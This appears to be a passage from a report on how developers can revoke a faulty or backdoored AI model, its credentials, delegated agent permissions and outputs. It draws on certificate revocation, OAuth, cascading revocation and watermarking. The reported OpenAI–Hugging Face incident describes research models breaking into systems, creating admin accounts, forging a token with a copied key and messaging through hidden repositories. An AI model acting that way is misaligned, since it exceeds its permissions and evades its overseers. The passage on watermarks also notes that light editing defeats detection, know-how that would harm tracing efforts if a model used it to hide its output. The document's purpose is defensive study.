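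These figures don't show how common such dependence is, because Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and people who didn't mind the change had no reason to use the hashtag. OpenAI was also replacing GPT-4o with a newer product and had not announced a dangerous fault. People who used the model for work might well have accepted its removal if it had been putting vulnerabilities in their code. Even so, the protest led OpenAI to partly reverse the withdrawal within days, and a developer with weak evidence of a fault could face the same pressure.

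Developers can reduce customers' dependence on a model at work by helping them test a substitute in advance. Emotional attachment is harder to deal with, because the model's fault may itself cause it. If flattery makes people fond of a model, for example, users will defend the most flattering models most strongly. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its removal. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend it.

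Wu recounts that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" in a post he later deleted. This was his opinion, not a company finding, and GPT-4o remained available for another three months. Had OpenAI officially agreed, it would have had to choose between keeping Altman's promise of notice and withdrawing the model quickly. Developers that promise notice should make an exception for confirmed faults and tell users about that exception before they come to depend on the model.

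## Expiry and key rotation as substitutes for revocation

Because revocation has worked badly on the web, certificate authorities and browser makers increasingly rely on expiry. If a certificate lasts only a week, someone who steals its key can use it for at most a week, even if nobody revokes the certificate. A developer could likewise give every model an expiry date at release.

The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

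1. Revocation fails because relying parties don't check for it.
2. Expiry needs no message, because the certificate itself contains the end date.
3. Short lifetimes can therefore replace revocation.

### Do short-lived certificates make revocation unnecessary?

The first premise is largely true. Chrome ignores most revocations, and checking is worse outside browsers. Alden (2025), in *Linux's missing CRL infrastructure*, reports that many Linux programs don't check for revocations at all. But better checking would not have been enough after Heartbleed, because most owners of exposed certificates still hadn't revoked them three weeks later. This strengthens the case for expiry, since a certificate expires even if its owner does nothing.

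The second premise is true of the thief's certificate. The thief in the café can block a revocation query, but he can't block an expiry date that the browser already has and can check with a roughly correct clock. For this reason, *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a decision by the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the rules for web certificates, calls validity periods "incredibly reliable".

Honest websites, however, now depend on the authority to keep issuing them certificates, and a site goes down if its next one doesn't arrive. Expiry is therefore a form of hard-fail, with the same risk that an outage at the authority takes honest sites offline. On May 8, 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for almost two and a half hours, according to VPNCentral's *Let's Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident*.

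Sites with very short-lived certificates have the least time to wait out such an outage. Let's Encrypt has offered six-day certificates (160 hours) to everyone since January 2026. Ristić (2026), in *Let's Encrypt's Six-Day Certificates Generally Available*, expects sites to renew them after about four days, which leaves 64 hours to spare, and concludes that somebody will have to work weekends. The May outage was much shorter than that, but a three-day outage would have taken some sites offline. A site that renews a 90-day certificate on day 60 has 30 days to spare. If its software tries once a day, it gets about thirty chances to renew, compared with three for a six-day certificate.

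Whether expiry can replace revocation depends partly on what happens to the key. Google's Adam Langley proposed years ago that certificates should last only a few days, so that owners could revoke one simply by not renewing it. He pointed out that the key could stay the same. But someone who has stolen that key can also use each new certificate, because certificates are public, and he loses access only if the owner discovers the theft. If the site creates a new key at every renewal, the thief loses access when the old certificate expires, even if nobody has noticed the theft.

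How well expiry substitutes for revocation also depends on how short the lifetime is. The certificate industry is cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to PostQuantum's *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025). In an article for APNIC, Huston doubts that this will help much, because attackers now need only minutes or hours, so 45 days is about as bad as 90.

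That is true of a quick attack, but some people keep access to a key for much longer. *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) examines cases where an outsider, such as a domain's former owner, still had a valid key for a website. It estimates that cutting the limit on certificate lifetimes from 398 days to 90 would reduce the total time that outsiders had such access by 75%. The number of certificates affected would fall less, by 1% to 56%, according to an industry presentation of the same title (Ma, 2024). If someone steals a key a week after the authority issues the certificate, the theft matters under either limit, but the certificate remains valid for another 83 days instead of 391.

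When revocation happens, it can reduce exposure more than a shorter lifetime would. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examined 675,000 certificates that remained valid after the registration of their domain names had lapsed. Most came from Let's Encrypt and had a 90-day lifetime, and they typically stayed valid for 75 days after the lapse. Few were revoked, but for those that were, revocation typically eliminated 92% of that period. A 45-day lifetime would help less than revocation in each case, but it would apply to every certificate.

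Six-day certificates can replace revocation for most purposes, since many browsers would take about that long to detect a revocation. Firefox is an exception because it updates its revocation list every 12 hours. A 47-day certificate is a poor substitute because a thief could use it for more than six weeks. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, says that Let's Encrypt has no plan to make the six-day version the default, so most sites will still need revocation.

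### Organisations that can't automate renewal

Replacing a certificate by hand is tedious once a year and hardly practical every few weeks. Of the 30 certificate authorities that took part in the vote on the 47-day limit, 25 supported it and five abstained. One that abstained, Taiwan's TWCA, warned that websites unable to automate renewal might go back to unencrypted connections, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. Browsers show only a subtle warning for an unencrypted site, so a careless owner could drop encryption to avoid renewals and leave visitors less safe.

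CertObserver's *When are TLS certificates renewed, and how often after expiration?* gives some idea of how often renewal fails. It covers 317 million certificates that expired in May 2026 and counts replacements issued up to five days late. The rate of late replacement was 6.0% for certificates that lasted about a year, but only 0.4% for those that lasted 90 to 100 days. Owners of the shorter-lived certificates are probably more likely to have automated renewal.

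These figures don't mean that forcing everyone to use short certificates will make renewal more reliable. An organisation that renews by hand would have to do so about eight times a year under the 47-day limit. If it is late 6% of the time, and each renewal is independent, the chance of at least one late renewal in a year rises from 6% to

1 − 0.94⁸ ≈ 39%.

With automation and a 0.4% failure rate, it would be about 3%. The limit therefore works well only if it leads organisations to automate, which is one of the effects its supporters hope for.

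Automation can also fail without anyone noticing. In June 2026, two test websites run by the certificate authority Certainly served expired certificates for 23 days. *Certainly*, an incident report by djeffery, attributes the lapse to an incompatible change in the software that obtained the certificates and a monitoring error that suppressed the alert. Since this can happen even at a certificate authority, a hospital should probably have someone check its automated renewals.

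### How long should a key last?

Organisations also set end dates for keys that don't have certificates. *Key rotation* means replacing a key with a new one and no longer accepting the old one. A key's *cryptoperiod* is the time during which people or systems may use it. The standard guide is *Recommendation for Key Management* (currently Revision 5), from NIST, the US government's standards institute. It recommends a cryptoperiod of at most about one to three years for a private key that signs files, and using some temporary keys for only one transaction.

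How long a key should stay in use depends on how likely it is to be stolen and how much damage a theft would do. The factors NIST lists include the strength of the encryption, the security of the building, staff turnover, the number of copies of the key and the cost of replacing it. With modern encryption, the main danger is that someone gets hold of the key. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a December draft of the next edition, makes this more explicit by explaining that the choice between one year and two depends mainly on the greater chance of unauthorised access over two years.

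Suppose the chance of theft is *r* per year, nobody ever notices a theft, and the owner replaces the key every *T* years. If *rT* is small, a thief will have a working key for roughly *rT*/2 of the time, so halving the cryptoperiod *T* roughly halves that share. With a 4% annual chance of theft, the share is about 4% for a two-year key and 2% for a one-year key.

More frequent rotation can increase risk, though. If staff have to carry or type in keys by hand, each replacement is another chance to leak the key or make a mistake, and NIST says that fewer, carefully controlled replacements may be safer. It also warns against short cryptoperiods where staying online is the priority and replacement often goes wrong.

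In a planned rotation, the owner can create the new key in advance, give everyone time to switch, and then destroy the old private key. The old public key can remain in use for years, because people still need it to check old signatures.

Replacing a key in an emergency is much harder. The owner has to stop signing with it immediately, tell everyone who relies on it and assess the damage. The owner also has to decide which old signatures to trust, as with a stolen code-signing key. If many people share the key, adding it to a revocation list may not be enough, and the owner may have to contact them directly. A spare key can speed up recovery if it wasn't stolen too.

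### Two failures to replace old credentials

In May 2023, a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, began reading email at about 25 organisations, including government agencies. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign access tokens for consumer accounts, and used it to forge tokens. A customer reported the attack on June 16, a month after it began, according to Security Affairs' *Chinese cyberspies obtained Microsoft signing key from Windows crash dump*. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that its email system did not properly check which kind of account a token was for, so tokens signed with a consumer key could also open business mailboxes.

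Vumetric's *Outlook Hack* (2023) describes the key as "inactive", but Microsoft's servers still accepted it. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. The company rotated such keys by hand and stopped in 2021 after a rotation caused a major outage. It also had no automatic alert for old keys that still worked. NIST's warning about manual rotation applied here, and Microsoft should have automated rotation after the outage.

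In October 2023, attackers broke into Okta, a company that manages employee logins for other businesses, and stole credentials belonging to Cloudflare. By its own account, Cloudflare replaced thousands of credentials but missed one access token and three service accounts (accounts for software rather than people) because it mistakenly thought they were unused. In November, an attacker used them to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug database and source code. After discovering the intrusion, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials.

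Key rotation can miss any credential that is missing from the organisation's inventory. NIST requires organisations to keep a list of all long-term keys, with their owners and expiry dates. Cloudflare's mistake shows that the list must also be right about whether a credential still works. A simple test is to try each old credential after the rotation and confirm that every system rejects it. A developer that retires a model should likewise try every name, reseller and internal tool through which people could reach it, and confirm that none still gives access.

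### Expiry dates for models

A key becomes riskier with age because thieves have had longer to steal it. A backdoor from pretraining is there from the first day, so a model doesn't become more likely to have one as it ages. An end date still limits exposure, because over time the model writes more code and gains access to more accounts, and more people have a chance to find the trigger.

Scheduled retirement is the easiest kind of expiry to enforce, because the provider of a hosted model can switch it off on the announced date without customers' cooperation. OpenAI gave developers about six months to stop using its original GPT-3 models. Regular retirements also give customers practice in testing and adopting replacements, which would help in an emergency.

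However, the replacement may have the same fault. In the earlier example, the hypothetical coder-3 had a backdoor that its developer found and dealt with after 93 days. Suppose the developer had instead replaced coder-3 with coder-4 after *T* days, and let *s* be the probability that coder-4 has the same backdoor. If the date of discovery doesn't change, early retirement shortens the expected exposure by

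(93 − *T*)(1 − *s*).

With *T* = 60 and *s* = 50%, this saves 16.5 days. If the developer trained both models on the same poisoned data and *s* is 90%, it saves only 3.3 days. Replacing the model is then much like getting a new website certificate for a stolen key. Frequent replacement can also introduce new faults, as when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic. Retiring models every two months for safety therefore seems unwise unless the developer tests each replacement thoroughly and has good reason to think it is cleaner.

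*Time-limited approval* would require a developer to retest a model to keep selling it. A regulator might approve the coding model for a year, after which the approval would lapse unless the model passed a new set of tests. This has an advantage over a permanent approval that the regulator can revoke, because nobody has to prove that the model is faulty before it goes offline. Tests also improve, so a model approved in 2025 might fail a scan with the tool Microsoft researchers published in February 2026.

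Repeating the same test is much less useful, because a scanner that can't detect a certain kind of backdoor this year won't detect it next year either. A slow regulator could also let approval lapse for hundreds of sound models, much as an outage at a certificate authority can take down legitimate websites. Officials would then be tempted to renew approvals automatically, which would defeat the purpose of expiry. A lapsed approval also has no effect on a downloaded copy unless its user complies or someone enforces the rule.

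A *renewable licence* is meant to let a developer revoke weights that customers already hold. The developer distributes encrypted weights, and a secure part of the customer's computer can decrypt them only with a licence that expires after, say, 30 days. To revoke the model, the developer stops issuing licences. All copies then stop working within 30 days, even if the customers never hear about the fault.

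Expiring licences for encrypted weights could work for companies that want to run a model on their own machines and are willing to accept the expiry, but they can't work for weights that are already available unencrypted. The computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an owner who defeats the protection once can make a copy that never expires. Ristić notes that the secure hardware areas used for this protection are difficult to get right. The licence also needs a clock that the owner can't turn back. Someone other than the developer should be able to renew licences, or every customer will lose the model if the developer goes out of business.

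Licence length involves the same trade-off as certificate length. A 90-day licence could leave a backdoored copy working for three months after the developer stops renewals, while a one-day licence would stop a sound model whenever one renewal failed.

None of these arrangements repairs the code the model has already written. If the developer discovers the backdoor a year after a routine retirement, it still has to announce a revocation with an effective date, even though nobody can use the model any more. NIST has the same rule for keys. An owner may need to revoke an expired key if it turns out to have been compromised.

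The developer needs the retired weights to investigate such a discovery. NIST wants owners to destroy an expired private key so that nobody can steal it, but a developer that destroyed coder-3 could not test a newly found trigger on it or work out which customers' code was at risk. The developer should keep an isolated copy of the weights and a record of when each customer used the model.

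## Withdrawing the accounts and permissions given to a model

Switching off coder-3, the hypothetical model with the backdoor, leaves its credentials valid. If the developer puts coder-2 back into the same product, coder-2 will normally keep using them. Customers have to revoke the credentials separately and may not know about all of them.

### How a model gets access

A model can act on other systems because a program around it turns its output into requests and attaches a credential to each one. A *delegated credential* is a key or token that lets a model act on behalf of a person or organisation. The simplest kind is an API key, which *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) defines as a static credential that often gives broad, lasting access. A customer can also give the model a service account with its own login and permissions.

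Many services instead use OAuth, a standard that lets a customer give a program limited access without sharing a password. The customer logs in to the service, such as a code-hosting site, and approves a list of permissions. The service's *authorization server* then usually issues two tokens to the program, called the *client* in OAuth. The client sends the *access token*, which often expires within hours, with every request. It uses the longer-lasting *refresh token* to get new access tokens.

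An agent (a model that carries out tasks in many steps) can also start sub-agents and pass its permissions to them. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that few systems verify these handovers cryptographically or make anyone clearly responsible for them.

### Cancelling an OAuth token

The standard procedure is RFC 7009, which Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, set out as follows:

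1. The client sends the token to the authorization server and identifies itself.
2. The server checks that it issued the token to this client, and refuses the request if it didn't.
3. The server invalidates the token.
4. If the token is a refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same approval, provided it is able to revoke access tokens at all. If the token is an access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid.
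5. The server reports success.

Cancelling only the access token may achieve very little, because the client can use the refresh token to get another. The server also reports success when the token it receives is invalid, so a developer who submits a garbled copy gets a success message while the real token still works. It is safer to try the old token afterwards to confirm that it no longer works.

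Only the client can use this procedure. If a customer suspects coder-3, they have to disconnect it on the service's settings page or ask the developer to act. The developer has to send a separate request for every token, which means at least 15,000 requests if 5,000 customers have each connected three services.

RFC 7009 was meant for cleaning up tokens, for example when a user logs out or uninstalls an app. Lodderstedt and colleagues state that it is not generally intended to protect against token theft.

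### Why a revoked token can keep working

Some access tokens are self-contained. The authorization server writes the permissions and expiry time into the token and signs it, so other servers can check it without contacting the authorization server.

Suppose the code-hosting site issues coder-3 a 60-minute token at noon, and the developer revokes it at 12:05. At 12:40 a thief uses a copy of the token to download a private repository. The server that stores the repository checks the token's signature and expiry time, finds both valid, and allows the download. The thief can keep using the token until 1:00, 55 minutes after the revocation. If revocations happen at random times, a 60-minute token will remain usable for an average of 30 minutes after it is revoked.

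Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest shorter token lifetimes as one remedy. A five-minute lifetime would limit the delay to five minutes, but the client would have to renew the token 12 times an hour. Alternatively, revocation can take effect immediately if the token is only a reference number. Whenever a server receives one, it queries the authorization server to check whether the token is still valid and what it permits, a process known as *token introspection*.

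Like the live certificate checks that browsers abandoned, these queries add delay and fail when the authorization server is down. The café thief could block a browser's query because he controlled the Wi-Fi, but he would rarely control the connection between a service's own servers. Hard-fail, which means refusing a request when the check gets no answer, is therefore more practical here. A service could accept self-contained tokens when a model reads files and require a live check before the model deletes a database.

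Permissions could outlast their revocation as early as 1976. IBM's experimental database System R checked a user's permission once and stored the result until the end of the transaction, so a revocation made partway through took effect only when the transaction ended.

A newer draft standard, *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), lets an outside party, such as a company's security software, ask an authorization server to revoke all of one user's tokens. The server must then cancel the user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again. Cancelling access tokens is optional, because it may not be technically feasible. The server's success message means only that revocation has begun.

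The server can confirm that it has finished by sending a notice through the *Shared Signals Framework*, a standard way for services to exchange security alerts. The *Continuous Access Evaluation Profile* (CAEP) defines the contents of such notices, including one for a revoked session. Both specifications come from the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body. Parecki's draft makes the notice optional too, so a security team should find out, before an agent is compromised, which of its services send one.

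### Cascading revocation

When a model has passed its permissions on to others, someone has to decide whether the recipients keep them. *Cascading revocation* means revoking a permission along with every permission whose granting depended on it. Griffiths and Wade (1976) worked out how to do this for System R in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*. Their principle was that revoking a grant should leave the records as if the grant had never been made.

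Suppose A and C can both give others access to a database, and each grant lets the recipient pass the access on. A grants access to B at time 10, B grants it to D at 15, and C grants it to B at 20. If A then revokes its grant, B keeps its access through C's grant. But D loses access, because without A's grant, B would have had no access to give at time 15.

In general, the system finds the time *m* when the user received its earliest remaining grant, and revokes everything the user granted before *m*. It then repeats the process for each user who lost a grant. Here *m* is 20, so the system revokes B's grant to D, which B made at 15.

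Comparing times also prevents a simple form of collusion. Suppose C isn't involved, and D grants the access back to B at time 20. A system that only checked whether B had another grant would let B and D keep each other authorised forever. Under the timestamp rule, B's grant to D at time 15 is revoked because B's only remaining grant dates from time 20. D then has no access to give, so its grant to B is revoked too.

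For example, A could be a company's engineering team, B its coding agent, C its database team and D a sub-agent that runs tests. The engineering team discovers that the coding agent is backdoored and revokes its grant to that agent. The test agent stops, but the company is hardly any safer even though the rule worked as designed, because the backdoored agent keeps its access through the database team and can authorise the test agent again.

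### Choosing how far a revocation reaches

*Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies revocations by three choices, which give eight combinations. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) explains these combinations with examples.

*Propagation* is the extent to which a revocation affects people further down the chain. A local revocation affects only the direct recipient, and the revoker takes over the grants that the recipient made. This suits an employee who changes jobs, because colleagues who received access from that employee should keep it. A global revocation also removes the grants the recipient made, which makes sense if the recipient abused its position.

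*Dominance* is whether a revocation also removes grants made by people other than the revoker. A weak revocation leaves those grants in place, while a strong one removes any whose grantors depend on the revoker for their own authority. In the example, the engineering team can't override the database team, because neither depends on the other. The owner of the database could, because everyone's authority comes from the owner.

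*Resilience* concerns whether the revoker deletes the grant or keeps it but blocks it with a "negative" permission, which can be lifted later.

For a confirmed backdoor, the owner should choose a strong global deletion. While a finding is still under investigation, a strong global block is better because it works like a suspension and keeps a record of what to restore. For a compromised model, the block's negative permissions should override positive ones from other grantors. Hagström and colleagues left open whether negative permissions do this, and Cramer and colleagues assume that they don't.

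In modern agent systems, several agents may share a sub-agent, sometimes across companies, which complicates revocation. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes that an agent should keep its authority as long as any unbroken chain of grants connects it to a trusted starting point. When someone revokes a grant, only the agents whose chains all ran through that grant lose access. This rule ignores timing, so in the database example the test agent would keep its access through the chain from C to B to D.

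Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had received authority from more than one source, and in eight the sharing crossed organisational boundaries. Cutting off everything below a revoked grant would have wrongly stopped a shared agent in 320 cases, all of which their method handled correctly. Revocation that stops at a company's boundary misses sub-agents that run elsewhere. These were replayed test workflows, so they don't show how often either mistake happens in practice.

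Their work also shows that revocation can fail when the engineering and database teams both revoke the coding agent's access at the same moment. If the software handles the two requests separately, each check may show that the agent still has the other grant, so the software would revoke nothing. It has to remove both grants before working out who has lost access.

When one team stops using a shared agent, preserving the agent is a good default. But if the agent itself is compromised, the authority it has from other sources is no reason to let it continue. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking everything an agent holds is appropriate in cases such as a stolen key.

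Cascading revocation also has to reach sub-agents that nobody can contact. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes one approach, in which a sub-agent's credentials remain valid only with regular proof that its parent is still active. When the parent stops, the sub-agent's credentials lapse. As with other forms of expiry, a network fault could disable sound agents.

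### What the token list doesn't show

Even a cascading revocation that works perfectly removes only recorded grants. A model that has worked in a company's accounts for three months will have left behind other things that keep working after every token is revoked.

| What the model left | Why cancelling its token doesn't help | What does help |
|---|---|---|
| A password or key it read | The password belongs to another account | Replacing it |
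| An account or key it created | The account has its own credentials | Deleting it |
| A scheduled job | The job may run under the service's own account | Deleting it |
| A message in a queue | Another service has already accepted it | Having that service reject it |

Exposed secrets are probably the most common problem with a coding model, because developers often leave passwords in configuration files. A log of the files the model opened shows which secrets to replace first. Without one, the customer has to assume that the model read everything it could reach. To find accounts and keys that the model created, the customer can list every account and key created during the exposure window and ask a named employee to vouch for each one. Some will be legitimate ones that the model set up on request, and deleting them may break a product.

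Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show how easily a company can be misled about whether an agent's work has stopped. In one example, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The company then successfully cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process end, but a remote worker still picks up the message and completes the reservation.

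One proposed solution first withdraws the authority behind the task, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Every service involved then starts rejecting late actions that rely on the old authority. The services also account for messages in transit, since two queues can both look empty while a message is travelling between them. The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success.

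In tests of the method, three runs that only cancelled the task or only withdrew the agent's authority still let a scheduled action through. Runs that also blocked old work rejected the action. The tests didn't involve real outside providers, and the method can't certify a service that offers no way to block or query old work. It also can't undo what the agent finished before the block was in place. For now, most companies will have to check their schedulers and queues by hand.

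### One agent, one user or a whole model version

What to revoke depends on where the fault is. If an attacker has hijacked a single agent with malicious instructions, the company should cancel that agent's credentials. If someone has broken into an employee's account, the company should cancel everything that acts on the employee's behalf, which is the purpose of Parecki's draft. A backdoor in coder-3 affects every agent that runs on it, for all customers.

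The last of these is the hardest, because ordinary OAuth revocation has no field for the model. RFC 7009 ties a token to the client, and Parecki's request identifies a user. Suppose 10,000 customers use the developer's coding product and 3,000 of them are on coder-3. They all use the same client, so a service that blocks it also cuts off the 7,000 on other versions. If another company has built coder-3 into its own product, the service can identify only that company's client, not the model.

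Developers could fix part of this without a new standard. They could register a separate client for each model version, although customers would then have to approve access again after every upgrade. They could also record which version used each token, which is less trouble but helps only if the developer is still in business and cooperates. Griffiths and Wade had a well-suited feature that let users attach a label to a grant. Revoking the labelled grant removed all further grants with that label, even if the recipient had the same permission from someone else. A label such as "coder-3" would let a customer remove every permission that the model had passed on under it.

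Researchers and standards bodies are working on better identities for agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by South and colleagues, separates the agent's identity from the user's, according to *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*. A service could then tell whether an employee or the employee's agent deleted a file, and revoke only the agent's access. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* also gives each generation of a self-modifying agent an identity separate from its operator's, and aims to prevent a rollback from restoring withdrawn authority. This is the closest to what coder-3 would need, but it identifies generations of one customer's agent rather than a model version that thousands of customers share.

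Kurtz and Krawiecka report that NIST began a project on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents in 2026, and they expect official standards to follow. They also recommend giving an agent access only for the duration of a task and revoking that access automatically afterwards. That would leave far fewer permissions to revoke in an emergency.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites, to copy data from companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. The chatbot's model did not cause the breach, but Drift had access to many companies' systems, as a coding agent would, and its owner, Salesloft, had to revoke that access quickly.

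*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the theft began by August 8 and lasted until at least August 18. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that Salesloft told customers that day to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the token theft. The notice therefore gave customers no reason to check what had been taken.

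The notice also wrongly said that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On August 28, Google's investigators confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and had used them on August 9 to read messages in a few Google accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. The email tokens had stayed valid for at least a week after the Salesforce tokens were revoked.

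Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5. By then it had replaced the keys that identified Drift to other services, which invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens at once, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. It couldn't do the same for connections that used API keys, so customers had to revoke those keys themselves at each outside service. Drift came back online on September 16, with some of its connections still switched off.

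The stolen data could still do harm after the tokens were cancelled. The attackers searched it for passwords and keys to cloud services, according to Larsen and colleagues, who urged customers to do the same and replace any they found. If a backdoored model had read the same records, its customers would also need to search them and replace any exposed passwords and keys.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

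OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, 2026, and Hugging Face revoked credentials before anyone knew whose models were responsible. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and had started replacing others as a precaution. The company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but could not identify the model.

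Hugging Face could protect its own systems without that information, but it could not stop the agents. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its research systems on July 19 and at first saw no connection. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. The match helped show that both companies were investigating the same incident. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

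OpenAI's clean-up on July 20 shows that a list of issued tokens can miss a lot. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the models had used to exchange messages. The models had also copied a signing key and used it to forge an administrator token. Cancelling that token would not have been enough, because anyone with the key could make another.

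On July 28, OpenAI disclosed that the models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services during the incident. OpenAI could notify the services but could not revoke those credentials itself, so the services or the account holders had to cancel them.

The company took longer to withdraw the models than to withdraw most of their access. By July 23, staff had reported that everything running on this family of research models was shut down, and the company had locked the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family. The checkpoint had received little traffic, and staff had overlooked it for six days, even though the research model had only ever been used internally.

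## Finding the outputs of a revoked model

Cancelling a model's credentials stops it from taking new actions, but the text and code it has already produced stay wherever people put them. To recheck that work, customers first have to find it. They can look in the provider's logs or their own records, check files for signed labels, or test text for a watermark.

### Logs and customer records

A provider's log is often the best evidence because it can link each output to a customer, a time, a prompt and an exact model version. The prompt is especially useful when the model has a backdoor with a known trigger. For example, the developer of the hypothetical coder-3 could search its logs for the trigger phrase and tell each customer which answers to check first.

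The developer should stop deleting logs as soon as it receives a credible report about a model, even if it isn't ready to suspend the model. Suppose it deletes prompts and outputs after 30 days, and the report of coder-3's backdoor arrives on day 90. The logs from the first 60 days are already gone. If the developer takes another 30 days to confirm the report and keeps deleting logs as usual, it will lose everything coder-3 wrote before the report.

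Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may insist on a *zero-retention contract*, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or outputs after answering. The provider can still use billing records to identify and warn customers who used coder-3, but it can't tell them what the model wrote. These customers often have the most sensitive work, and anyone who signs such a contract should keep their own log because the provider will have no copy of the outputs.

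A customer's log can also show where an output went, which the provider rarely knows. The log needs to include the exact model version, not just an alias such as "coder-latest". Even a carefully kept log won't show that an employee copied an answer from a chat window into a report.

### Signed labels on files

When Claude creates an image or another supported file, Anthropic attaches a signed note that the file was made or processed with Claude. The note follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers also use to record where a picture came from. Because the note is signed, it is strong evidence that Claude was used.

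A missing AI label is weak evidence that a file did not come from the model, because labels are easily lost. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that converting, resaving or taking a screenshot of a file can remove its label. OpenAI therefore adds both a C2PA label and an invisible watermark to its images, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Labels are little help with code or prose, because people constantly copy them from one file to another.

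### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and". The next word could equally well be "overcast" or "grey", and a model normally chooses between them using a random number. A watermarked model instead uses a secret key and the preceding words, so anyone with the key can later check whether the word choices fit this pattern.

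Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind researchers developed for Gemini. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it picks each token (a word or part of one):

1. The software combines the secret key with the last four tokens to produce a number called a seed.
2. The seed gives every possible next token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament.
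3. The software draws candidates using the model's usual probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. A three-round tournament has eight candidates.
4. The candidates compete in pairs. The higher score wins, and chance decides ties. The model writes the token that wins the final round.

Suppose there is only one round, and "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. If the seed gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its probability rises from 50% to 75%. With different preceding words, the seed is just as likely to give "grey" the 1 and "overcast" the 0, so neither word becomes more common overall. Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

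The detector uses the key to recompute the scores of the tokens in a text and takes their average. It doesn't need to run the model. Ordinary text averages about 0.5. In the one-round example, watermarked text averages

0.5 + 0.125*f*,

where *f* is the share of tokens for which the model had a free choice between two equally good options. If every token is a free choice, the detector needs about 200 tokens to catch 90% of watermarked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of others. If only one token in ten is a free choice, it needs about 21,000, because the length required grows with 1/*f*².

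Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which makes the pattern detectable in much shorter texts. But extra rounds can't help where the model has only one sensible option.

### What the marks can show

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act and applies it worldwide. Anthropic says a positive result means only that Claude was probably involved at some point, perhaps only by editing the text heavily. The mark doesn't identify a user, an organisation or a conversation. It is weak in short passages and in factual text, where often only one word is right. For example, the next word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" has to be "Mathematica".

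Code has even less room for a watermark because changing a term can break the program. Anthropic says the watermark can appear where the wording is arbitrary, such as in comments. If coder-3 used the same method, a comment might contain part of the watermark while the vulnerable line below it contained none.

A watermark also has to be in place before anyone discovers the fault. Anthropic's August announcement covered future models, so the text Fable 5 wrote in the three days before its June suspension presumably has no watermark. The company has since added watermarks to older models, and its help page now lists 19 models that support them. For six of these, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control randomness.

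OpenAI followed in October with a different method, textGrain, which it is rolling out by default for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. API customers can choose to turn it on. Rijo reports that, at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics.

Modest editing makes a watermark much harder to detect. *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026) cites press reports that replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut OpenAI's detection rate from about 92% to 66%, and that changing 25% of the words cut it to 17%.

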